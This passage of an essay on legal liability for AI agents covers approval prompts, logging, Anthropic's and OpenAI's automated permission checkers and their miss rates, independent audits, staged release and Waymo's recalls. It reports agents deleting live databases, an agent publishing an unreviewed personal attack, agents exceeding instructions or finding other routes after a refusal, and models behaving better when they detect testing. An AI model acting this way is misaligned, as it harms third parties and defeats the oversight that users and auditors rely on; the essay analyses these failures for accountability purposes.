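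The specialists Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted logs to include the agent's reasoning steps and its permissions at the time. But detailed logs can expose private data, and Shavit and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

A missing log is a weak basis for a claim over a single accident, since a log would not have prevented it. The claim is stronger if a hospital's agent misranked patients for a month and nobody could tell without a log. Elsayed and Jones surveyed 370 executives and found that 76% considered audit trails critical or highly critical, as did 80% for automatic blocks on forbidden actions. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence that companies regard both as basic precautions. But the survey measured opinions rather than practice, and the researchers work for Credo AI, which sells governance software.

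Logs may matter more as proof. Yao would let courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging. US courts can already let jurors assume that evidence would have hurt a party's case if that party destroyed it despite a duty to keep it. Penalising a company for records it never made would go further, although the *Haft* drowning case offers some support, since the missing lifeguard would have been a witness.

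### One payment from request to execution

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. No payment may exceed $10,000, and a manager must approve anything over $1,000. The manager tells the agent to pay Hill Roofing's invoice for $4,800. The agent looks up the account number but picks the one for Hill Roofing Supplies, a different company.

The payment is below the cap, so it goes to the manager for approval. The manager sees a box reading "Pay Hill Roofing $4,800?", recognises the invoice and clicks yes. The bank sends the money to the wrong company. The log shows the account number, but nobody looks at it until the roofer complains three weeks later.

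Every limit worked as its designers intended. The mistake happened because no person or program checked the account number against the roofer's. A second approval box with the same wording would not have prevented it.

The firm could restrict payments to a list of approved accounts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports simulated tests of a system that checks agents' actions in this way. In one banking task, it caught an agent sending money to a placeholder for an unknown account number. It also raised false alarms in 22 test runs. In 15 of these, the user had named the recipient only in ordinary text, which the list did not take into account. A similar list might stop the agent from paying a new roofer as the manager instructed.

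A cheaper precaution would be to show in the approval box the account number and whether the firm had paid that account before. Leaving this out looks careless because it would cost almost nothing to include. The firm would still have to prove that the manager would have noticed the difference. Because its loss is purely financial, it would probably have to rely on its contract with the developer.

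### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao proposes a standard of care for developers based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together. In Bratman's account, partners have plans that fit together, they respond to each other, and each knows what the other intends. Yao does not think that AI agents share plans in this sense, but users often treat them as if they did and supervise them less as a result. Under the Reasonable Agent Standard, a developer would take reasonable care by building four features into the agent:

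- Verification gates: the agent describes any high-risk action and gets confirmation first. High-risk actions are those that are irreversible, affect third parties, involve significant money or have legal consequences.
- Epistemic transparency: the agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is when someone might rely on its advice.
- Runtime grounding: during long or sensitive tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal.
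- Forensic logging: the developer or deployer keeps records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Yao applies the standard to four cases.

| Case | What went wrong | Missing feature | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davos | The agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship | Verification gate | The developer, tool provider or deployer, with a share for the user if he knowingly gave the agent authority to make contracts |
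| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | Epistemic transparency | The developer if the program presented the inventions as real cases; the lawyers if it told them to check |
| A companion chatbot, based on the allegations in *Garcia* and a similar case | The chatbot came to encourage self-harm, though the user had not asked for this | Runtime grounding | The developer, under strict products liability |
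| A coding agent's blog post | After a software maintainer rejected its code, the agent published a personal attack that its operator had not reviewed | Verification gate and runtime grounding | Possibly the developer or deployer first, and the operator depending on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent |

For cases like Davos, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client sets the goal and is generally not liable for how the contractor pursues it. This comparison helps explain why Heyneman might escape liability, but not why the developer should be liable. An injured person can sue a human contractor but not an AI agent, so Yao also compares the developer to someone who gives a contractor dangerous tools without any restraints. That is an ordinary negligence argument and does not depend on the contractor comparison.

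The standard's main advantage is that jurors can check whether a feature exists without judging a neural network. Yao also notes that the gates in Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, respond to technical risks, such as running a command. A harmful promise or accusation can be technically trivial, so it may not trigger these gates.

Some users deliberately switch an agent to an autonomous mode. Yao would assign these users more of the fault if their choice was informed and specific, but would not excuse a design that let the agent publish false accusations about someone else. This seems right, because the accused person never agreed to the setting.

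It is also easy to include the listed features but implement them badly. The building firm's agent had an approval step and a log, and the money still went to the wrong company. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and that the standard needs testing. Until it has been tested, courts would do better to treat the four features as a guide to what might be missing than as a definition of reasonable care.

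### Design as evidence of fault

Mukherjee and Chang offer a more flexible approach called Operational Agency. It treats an agent's goals as evidence of what its makers intended, its predictions as evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safety design as evidence of how much care they took. A court would weigh the cost of a better design against the risk, as under the Hand formula. Relevant precautions include human oversight and limits on creating further agents. A developer would have a weaker case if it never tested its safeguards with simulated attacks, or chose fragile safeguards when stronger ones were feasible. A developer that followed a recognised risk management framework could cite that in its defence.

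The agent's records can help a court estimate the risk. If the payment agent had logged the match between "Hill Roofing" and the account as doubtful, the developer could hardly argue that a mistaken payment was unforeseeable, and would have to explain why the system paid anyway.

Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that developers cannot claim ignorance of risks described in their models' training data. A model trained on much of the internet has processed accounts of almost every kind of accident, so this rule would make nearly everything foreseeable. A specific warning just before the harm is much better evidence that the harm was foreseeable, though it is weaker if the system produces thousands of similar warnings a day, most of them false.

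### Approval fatigue

Shavit and colleagues worried that human approval would become a "rubber stamp", and suggested that a second AI system could monitor the first. Developers have since moved in that direction. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. In August, Anthropic made a similar feature, auto mode, the default for Claude Code on several of its plans.

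Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once per session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

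Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers may have been less careful than people at work because they had no projects of their own at risk. But even real users who were three times as alert would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

Automated checks did much better, though they also let some harmful actions through.

| Who or what checked | Actions tested | Share stopped |
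|---|---|---|
| Human testers | One clearly dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 89% |
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what an Anthropic employee wanted | 83% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks devised with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 93% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 90.3% |

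The 52 real actions are the closest to what happened at PocketOS, but with so few, auto mode's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that in most of the misses it examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) points to a partial remedy, which is to specify exactly what the agent may change.

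Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent took a serious harmful action without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may reflect who used each mode and for what tasks.

### Is a box that everyone clicks reasonable care?

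Requiring human approval prevents harm only to the extent that reviewers pay attention to what they approve. Paying a chemist $40,000 a year to approve the warehouse agent's orders was worthwhile because the chemist would catch three-quarters of the dangerous ones. A chemist who caught only 13.6% would prevent $13,600 of expected harm a year, and the company could not reasonably claim that hiring that chemist dealt with the danger.

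A developer whose own data shows that users approve almost every action can foresee that they will approve a disastrous one. Now that Anthropic has published its figures, other makers of coding agents should know this too. The user who approved the action may still be partly at fault, but a third party whose data the agent deletes has not consented.

In Anthropic's experiment, the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode would have allowed. Adding the approval box to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, so it does not follow that developers must use both. For the same reason, a plaintiff who objected to a developer replacing routine approvals with auto mode would struggle to prove that the change caused the harm.

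A better complaint might be that the automated check was too lenient. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the first of auto mode's two stages missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reviews whatever the first flags, which reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17%. If an agent deleted a database after the first stage flagged the command and the second cleared it, the owner could argue that the first stage's block should stand for deletions. Anthropic could reply that many people would turn the check off if it blocked one ordinary action in twelve. That argument is good for routine work but weaker when the action would delete live data.

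Human approval can still be valuable if people are asked rarely and given something substantial to review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, although they may often reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface are irreversible. If a similar proportion applied elsewhere, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user about eight times per thousand actions.

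Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval for every action. It found that experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but the experienced users also interrupted it more often. This suggests many of them supervise the agent by watching it. Watching is a reasonable substitute for approving each action when the user can reverse a mistake, but it would have done little to protect PocketOS, whose data disappeared in nine seconds.

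Deployers can also weaken these protections. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. A company that lets employees switch off these checks on computers with access to customers' data will have difficulty blaming the developer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments even with the automated check on. A deployer that ignored both recommendations could not rely on auto mode alone to prove reasonable care.

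## Independent audits

Most of the figures on how well approval checks work come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents. A jury may prefer evidence from somebody with less at stake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines an independent audit as one in which outsiders use non-public information to check a company's safety claims and to compare its systems and practices with a standard. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. His co-authors include Weil and Ramakrishnan, who disagree about strict liability.

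Anthropic designed its study of how often people approve dangerous commands and decided what to publish, so the study was internal testing even though the testers came from outside. Certification usually follows an audit, but a certificate records only that a company or product met a standard. The audit report is more useful in court because it can describe what the auditor tested and any reservations the auditor had.

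### What auditors examine

An auditor can test the model itself, the deployed system (the model plus its tools, permissions and filters), or the company's procedures, such as who may approve a release. Testing only one of these can miss risks that arise from how they combine. An auditor who had tested only the model behind Cursor might have found little wrong, because the PocketOS deletion also required a stray token and a cloud provider that accepted it. A developer may also show the auditor its safest product while its own staff use a riskier model with wider permissions. Brundage and his co-authors therefore want auditors to assess the whole company.

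Their proposal covers only developers. Someone else would have to check how a hospital, for example, had set up its scheduling agent, and they think such an audit is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited.

The least intrusive audits give the auditor roughly the access a customer has, plus a choice of model versions and the ability to switch off safety filters. More thorough ones add training logs, records of past incidents and interviews with staff. The auditor then writes a report that states the audit's scope, its conclusions and how confident the auditor is in them. The company can correct factual errors in the report and may fix problems before anything becomes public. Outsiders often get only a summary.

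### Audited against what?

| Standard | What it covers | Can a company get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation identifies and manages AI risks | No, it is voluntary guidance from a US federal agency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system for AI | Yes, from an accredited certification body |
| AIUC-1 | Risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions | Yes, from the company that wrote the standard |

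In July 2025, the international standards organisation ISO published requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). A certificate still provides little information about a particular agent, because a company could have a good process for reviewing risks and nevertheless release an agent that deletes databases.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what a court would want to know. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the insurance firm where Trout works, launched the standard in 2025. The standard has more than 50 controls, and the company repeats its technical tests every quarter. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent and tools to submit. The vendor also picks the auditor.

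The US government is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 NIST, which wrote the risk management framework, began an initiative on agent standards that includes research on security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative may lead to formal guidance on agents.

### What an audit can prove about care

A developer can use an audit to show that it looked for known dangers. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, the maker of a coding agent would want a report showing that someone had tested whether the agent destroys live data or uses credentials it finds. Fathom, an AI policy group, sympathises with jurors who must decide whether a company chose sensible tests years earlier, when the field was young. An auditor's judgment made at the time gives the developer some protection against being judged in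 hindsight.

An audit is more persuasive if the auditor also checked what the developer did with the results. The auditor can repeat a sample of the developer's tests to see whether it reported only favorable results, and can read the records of a release decision to see whether managers followed their own policy. If the auditor found that the agent could delete backups, the developer will want the report to also show the fix and a successful retest, because a report that shows only the problem helps the plaintiff.

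The auditor must also have examined the version that caused the harm. Brundage and his co-authors suggest comparing statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models. That would show whether the model had been replaced, but the auditor would also have to compare the agent's tools and permissions.

A clean report is evidence only about what the auditor tested. One sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding would be useful to a developer if a criminal used the system to attack a bank, but irrelevant if the system ordered the wrong chemicals.

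### When the agent changes after its audit

Suppose the chemical warehouse pays $60,000 for an audit in January. Its agent can buy from one supplier, and a chemist approves or cancels every order. The auditor reviews 2,000 past orders and is satisfied. In April the developer replaces the model. In June the company connects the agent to a second supplier, which sells stronger oxidisers. It also replaces the chemist with an automatic check that refuses dangerous orders and lets the agent try again.

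*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much one can infer about a changed agent from its old logs. The table applies this reasoning to each change separately and assumes that the new model places the same order as the old one for 1,900 of the same 2,000 requests.

| Change | What the January records still cover | What needs new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The 1,900 requests that produce the same order | The other 100 |
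| Second supplier | Nothing about its products | Test orders from the new catalogue |
| Automatic check with retries | Orders that both the chemist and the check would allow | What the agent orders after a refusal |

The retries are easy to overlook. An agent that meets a refusal may find another way to get the same chemical, so a stricter check is not necessarily safer than a lenient one. The January log contains no examples of this because the chemist's cancellations were final. Zhao and colleagues ran into this problem with an agent working in a sandbox, where a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to decide whether either of two checks with retries was acceptable. When they reran only the blocked runs from saved states, they reached the same decisions as they did with a live test and used about half as many calls to the agent.

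The old records are also useless if something else has changed unnoticed. A developer can update a model without changing its name, so the warehouse might not know about the April replacement unless it asks.

If an order from the second supplier starts a fire in August, the January audit is poor evidence that the company took care with that supplier. The neighbour's lawyer will say that the company knew what the auditor had tested and should have paid for a retest. A $6,000 test of the new catalogue would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of a $5 million fire by more than 0.12 percentage points. The neighbour would still have to prove that the test would probably have exposed the problem.

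Brundage and his co-authors propose that every audit finding apply only to a stated model version and configuration, and lapse when either changes materially. They admit that there is no agreement on which changes are material. A new tool that lets an agent buy, delete or send things should surely count.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. As safeguards, the rules allowed the regulator to strip a dishonest auditor of its licence and barred a firm from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper set of measurements would usually have cost.

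Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
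- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of the readings were false reports that a factory was within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories they did not have to please, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

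The factories' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the four rules together, so they cannot separate their effects, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. The rules may also have less effect in AI. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney's emissions two weeks later, but an AI agent may have changed by then, and there is no agreed unit for measuring its safety. Gujarat's regulator also punished violations fairly often, so factories had a reason to respond to honest reports.

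Even so, the experiment is evidence against relying on a professional code to keep AI auditors honest while developers can hire and drop them. Brundage and his co-authors want disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures are sensible, but they resemble the safeguards that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and his co-authors recognise the problem and want other ways of paying auditors, though they would require payment by someone other than the developer only for the more demanding audits.

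Without waiting for legislation, a developer could let an outside body choose its auditor, and could pay the fee in advance and fund surprise re-checks. A jury would have good reason to trust that audit more than one from a firm that hopes the developer will rehire it.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer that relies heavily on software to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the software every year for racial and gender bias, and must publish a summary of the results.

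*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others had not necessarily broken the law, which applies only if the software largely replaces human judgment or carries more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this test, and outsiders can seldom tell whether it does.

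Auditors compare how often each group passes the screening, so if 50% of men and 40% of women pass, the ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and almost every published ratio was above that. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. The auditors also had limited access, because software vendors, not employers, usually hold the training data.

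The latest official review, published by New York State's Comptroller in December 2025, found that the city had barely enforced the law. City officials had found one problem when they looked at the audits of 32 companies, but state reviewers found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that some of these concerned the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors. When the state reviewers tried to complain about hiring software through the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the right department.

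The city accepted most of the recommendations but declined to look for violations that no one has complained about. Enforcement may become stricter anyway. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the enforcement agency has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and that automated decisions are among its priorities.

An audit posted on an employer's website is therefore weak evidence that the employer took reasonable care. The New York audits also measure only one kind of bias in screening software, so they would not show whether a hiring agent might, for example, email confidential applications to a stranger.

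### Assurance levels for frontier developers

Brundage and his co-authors propose four levels of audit for frontier developers. They stress that the costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and access | Rough cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly customer-style access to one system | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between written policy and practice; undisclosed systems |
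| 2 | Several months; internal records, samples of training logs, interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; full access to models and relevant decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous; surprise inspections, checks on the computing hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

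The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the most advanced. In January 2026, it described level 3 as possibly feasible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

Level 2 audits are the most useful in a negligence case. A level 1 auditor relies largely on the company's own account of how it works, whereas a level 2 auditor can discover that engineers skipped a test that company policy required. The price is also modest for a large developer. In Ramakrishnan's example of a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, a $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by 0.0005 percentage points. A court could hardly expect a small firm with a low-risk product, such as appointment reminders for dentists, to spend as much on an audit.

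At the first two levels, an auditor cannot rule out that the company is deceiving it. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A developer could similarly give the auditor a safer version of its agent. Even an honest developer can have this problem, because the agent might behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it.

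Outsiders see what developers choose to show them. When Brundage launched AVERI, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported that nobody was forcing the leading companies to allow such audits or report them in a standard way. The best assessments then reached about level 1. Evaluators could query several versions of a model, and sometimes read its written reasoning, under confidential contracts that developers negotiated one by one. OpenAI had published excerpts from its contracts. British and American government institutes had tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Anthropic and the British institute had also tested secure hardware that lets each side keep its secrets during an evaluation, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

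### Do audits become paper exercises?

Companies can learn to pass audits without becoming safer. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Operators and officials followed formal procedures while practising what the researchers call "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI developer could do the same by commissioning audits that exclude the agent its engineers are worried about.

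Some features of AIUC-1 could encourage lax certification. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of its controls. The company behind it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the agents' makers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps vendors fix gaps before testing the result. Its founders answer that they would lose money on claims if they certified dangerous agents. That incentive is real but weak while the company is trying to win customers and large claims are still rare.

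Brundage and his co-authors would respond by giving auditors more freedom. An auditor would choose its own tests, follow up anything suspicious, and assume the worst if a company withheld information without good reason. A private non-profit body would inspect the auditors against government-approved standards, much as one has inspected US accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism about this approach. Before it began, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable, and new incentives improved them within two years.

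A lawsuit can also expose a poor audit. The plaintiff's expert can use the audit's scope section to show that nobody tested the tool that caused the accident. But most cases settle before trial, and some jurors will trust any certificate with a well-known name on it. Judges should let the jury hear who chose the auditor, who paid and what the auditor was not allowed to see.

### Can an injured stranger sue the auditor?

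The rule in *Ultramares*, which protected careless accountants from a lender they had no contract with, concerns financial loss. Auditors have less protection when someone suffers physical harm. Many US courts follow section 324A of the Second Restatement of Torts, which covers anyone who takes on work for a client and should recognise that the work is necessary to protect other people. Anyone who does such work carelessly is liable for physical harm to a third party if their carelessness increased the risk, if they took over a duty that the client owed to the victim, or if the client or the victim relied on their work.

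In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let an injured man pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes pursue a claim against Hearst, whose magazine's seal of approval had led her to buy them.

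The warehouse's neighbour never saw the audit report, so the neighbour would have to show that the warehouse company relied on it. That would be fairly easy if the company stopped paying the chemist because the auditor had called the agent safe, but much harder if the company filed the report and changed nothing. The auditor would also have a good defence if the fire came from the second supplier's products, which the auditor had never agreed to test. A clear statement of scope therefore protects an honest auditor better than a disclaimer in its contract, because the disclaimer does not bind the neighbour.

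English courts distinguish between injury and property damage. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor allowed a damaged ship to sail after temporary repairs, and it sank. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's organisation owed no duty to the cargo's owners. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly did owe a duty to a passenger hurt in a crash. On these authorities, the family of a night guard killed in the warehouse fire would have a much better claim against the auditor than the owner of the building next door would.

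Many AI auditors are small, and liability for a single fire could far exceed their fees. If they fear bankruptcy, they may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems or write reports too vague to be useful. Brundage and his co-authors recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as victims still have someone to sue. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because the Gujarat auditors became more honest when somebody checked their work and paid them for accuracy. Requiring auditors to carry insurance, and holding them liable only for careless work within their stated scope, would keep some pressure on them to be accurate.

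## Releasing an agent in stages

An audit can find only the dangers the auditor looks for. A company may discover others by first releasing an agent to a few people, limiting the damage it can do, and watching it closely. Ramakrishnan calls this staged release if the company widens access over time. In a structured release, different groups get different levels of access. For example, trusted researchers might receive the model itself, while the public can only send it requests.

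Suppose a company is about to sell a coding agent similar to the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Its plan might look like this.

| Stage | Who uses the agent, and on what | Go on after | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's engineers, on copies of databases in a sandbox | 3,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion | The agent leaves the sandbox or uses a credential nobody gave it |
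| Small trial | 200 volunteers, on projects with tested backups | 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised deletion | It makes one unauthorised deletion |
| Wider access | Any customer, still on projects with backups | Six months without a serious failure that engineers cannot explain and fix | Two customers report the same serious failure |
| More permissions | Any customer, on live databases, with human approval for deletions | A new trial for each further permission | It deletes live data that the customer did not knowingly agree to lose |

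The company should write down these conditions before it starts, because managers with a launch date will be tempted to explain away a failure. If they ignore a condition, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of carelessness, although breaking an internal rule is not automatically negligent.

A company can go back a stage only if it still controls the agent. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor it, change it and suspend users. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the internal numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Ramakrishnan adds that people sometimes find the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, so even a long trial before release may miss some abilities.

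### Fewer victims and earlier warning

Suppose the coding agent has a flaw that makes it delete the wrong database once in every 1,000 tasks. If the company releases it to everyone and customers run a million tasks in the first week, the agent will delete the wrong database about 1,000 times. A trial of 3,000 tasks would cause about three such deletions, with a 95% chance of at least one, which would expose the flaw.

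If each deletion costs a customer $5,000, the trial prevents about $4.7 million of harm on average when the flaw exists. Under the Hand formula, a trial that costs $200,000, mostly in delayed sales, is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is more than about 4%. After the Replit and PocketOS deletions, a jury could easily conclude that the chance was higher than that.

A plaintiff would have more trouble proving causation if the flaw were rarer. If the agent deleted the wrong database only once in 100,000 tasks, the same trial would have had about a 3% chance of revealing the flaw. The company may have been careless to skip the trial, but the trial would probably not have saved this plaintiff's data.

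A trial also gives the company actual knowledge of whatever goes wrong. If the company sees the agent delete a volunteer's database and expands the release without finding the cause, it might face punitive damages. The trial therefore helps the company in court only if somebody reads the results and has the authority to delay the next stage.

### What 3,000 clean tasks prove

If an agent fails on each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the failure rate for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

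(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Clean tasks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that would mean in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the agent's true failure rate may be far below 0.1%, but the trial does not prove this. If the agent fails once in those 3,000 tasks, the upper bound on that rate rises to about 0.16%.

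These numbers are discouraging for a single deployer. The chemical warehouse's agent had a 2% chance of causing a fire each year. If the warehouse places 2,000 orders a year, about one order in 100,000 would cause a fire. To rule out a rate that high, the warehouse would need 300,000 orders without a fire, which would take 150 years. The developer could collect that many in one year by pooling records from 150 similar warehouses, so it is reasonable to expect more statistical evidence from a developer than from its customers.

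Even the pooled figure assumes that tasks are independent, which agents' tasks seldom are. If 30 customers each run 100 nearly identical tasks, the trial may provide little more evidence than 30 tasks would. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents may also share memory, budgets or tools, so testing one agent at a time can miss failures that arise when several work together.

A low-stakes trial also leaves out the tasks that matter most. If no volunteer gave the coding agent access to a live database, the company has no examples of the agent working on one without causing harm, however many other tasks it completed safely. And if the developer replaces the model partway through the trial, it cannot simply add the old model's successes to the new one's.

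Disasters are the hardest case because a company cannot wait for a few of them to measure how often they happen. It can instead count near misses, such as times when a permission check stopped the agent from deleting data. A rise in near misses is a good reason to go back a stage, but a low number is weaker evidence of safety, since a disaster may happen without any near misses first.

### Waymo's record

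Driverless cars are the best-documented example of staged release. Waymo, which began in 2009 as a Google project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. The company started taking passengers on freeways only in November 2025. A year later it allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

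Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the places where it operates. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 840 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance.

The company has an interest in the result, but independent research also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only the kind people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

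The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cautioned that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

A more serious difficulty is that Waymo keeps changing its software, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo defends pooling data from different versions because each version alone has driven fewer miles, which makes its crash rate harder to estimate. That argument is fair when measuring Waymo's overall effect on road safety, but weak as a reply to someone injured by a new version. For new versions, Waymo relies on separate safety checks before release. Even the pooled mileage is too small for Waymo to judge whether its cars cause fewer deaths.

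The comparison also covers only surface streets, and Waymo's worst difficulties in 2026 were on freeways.

### Three returns to the freeway

Waymo described the early incidents in a filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Six times in April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

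Waymo then recalled the software on all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. The update improved their ability to recognise construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and passengers gradually returned to the freeways from late July, according to Sataua.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, near Burlingame in California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two further recalls.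 The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

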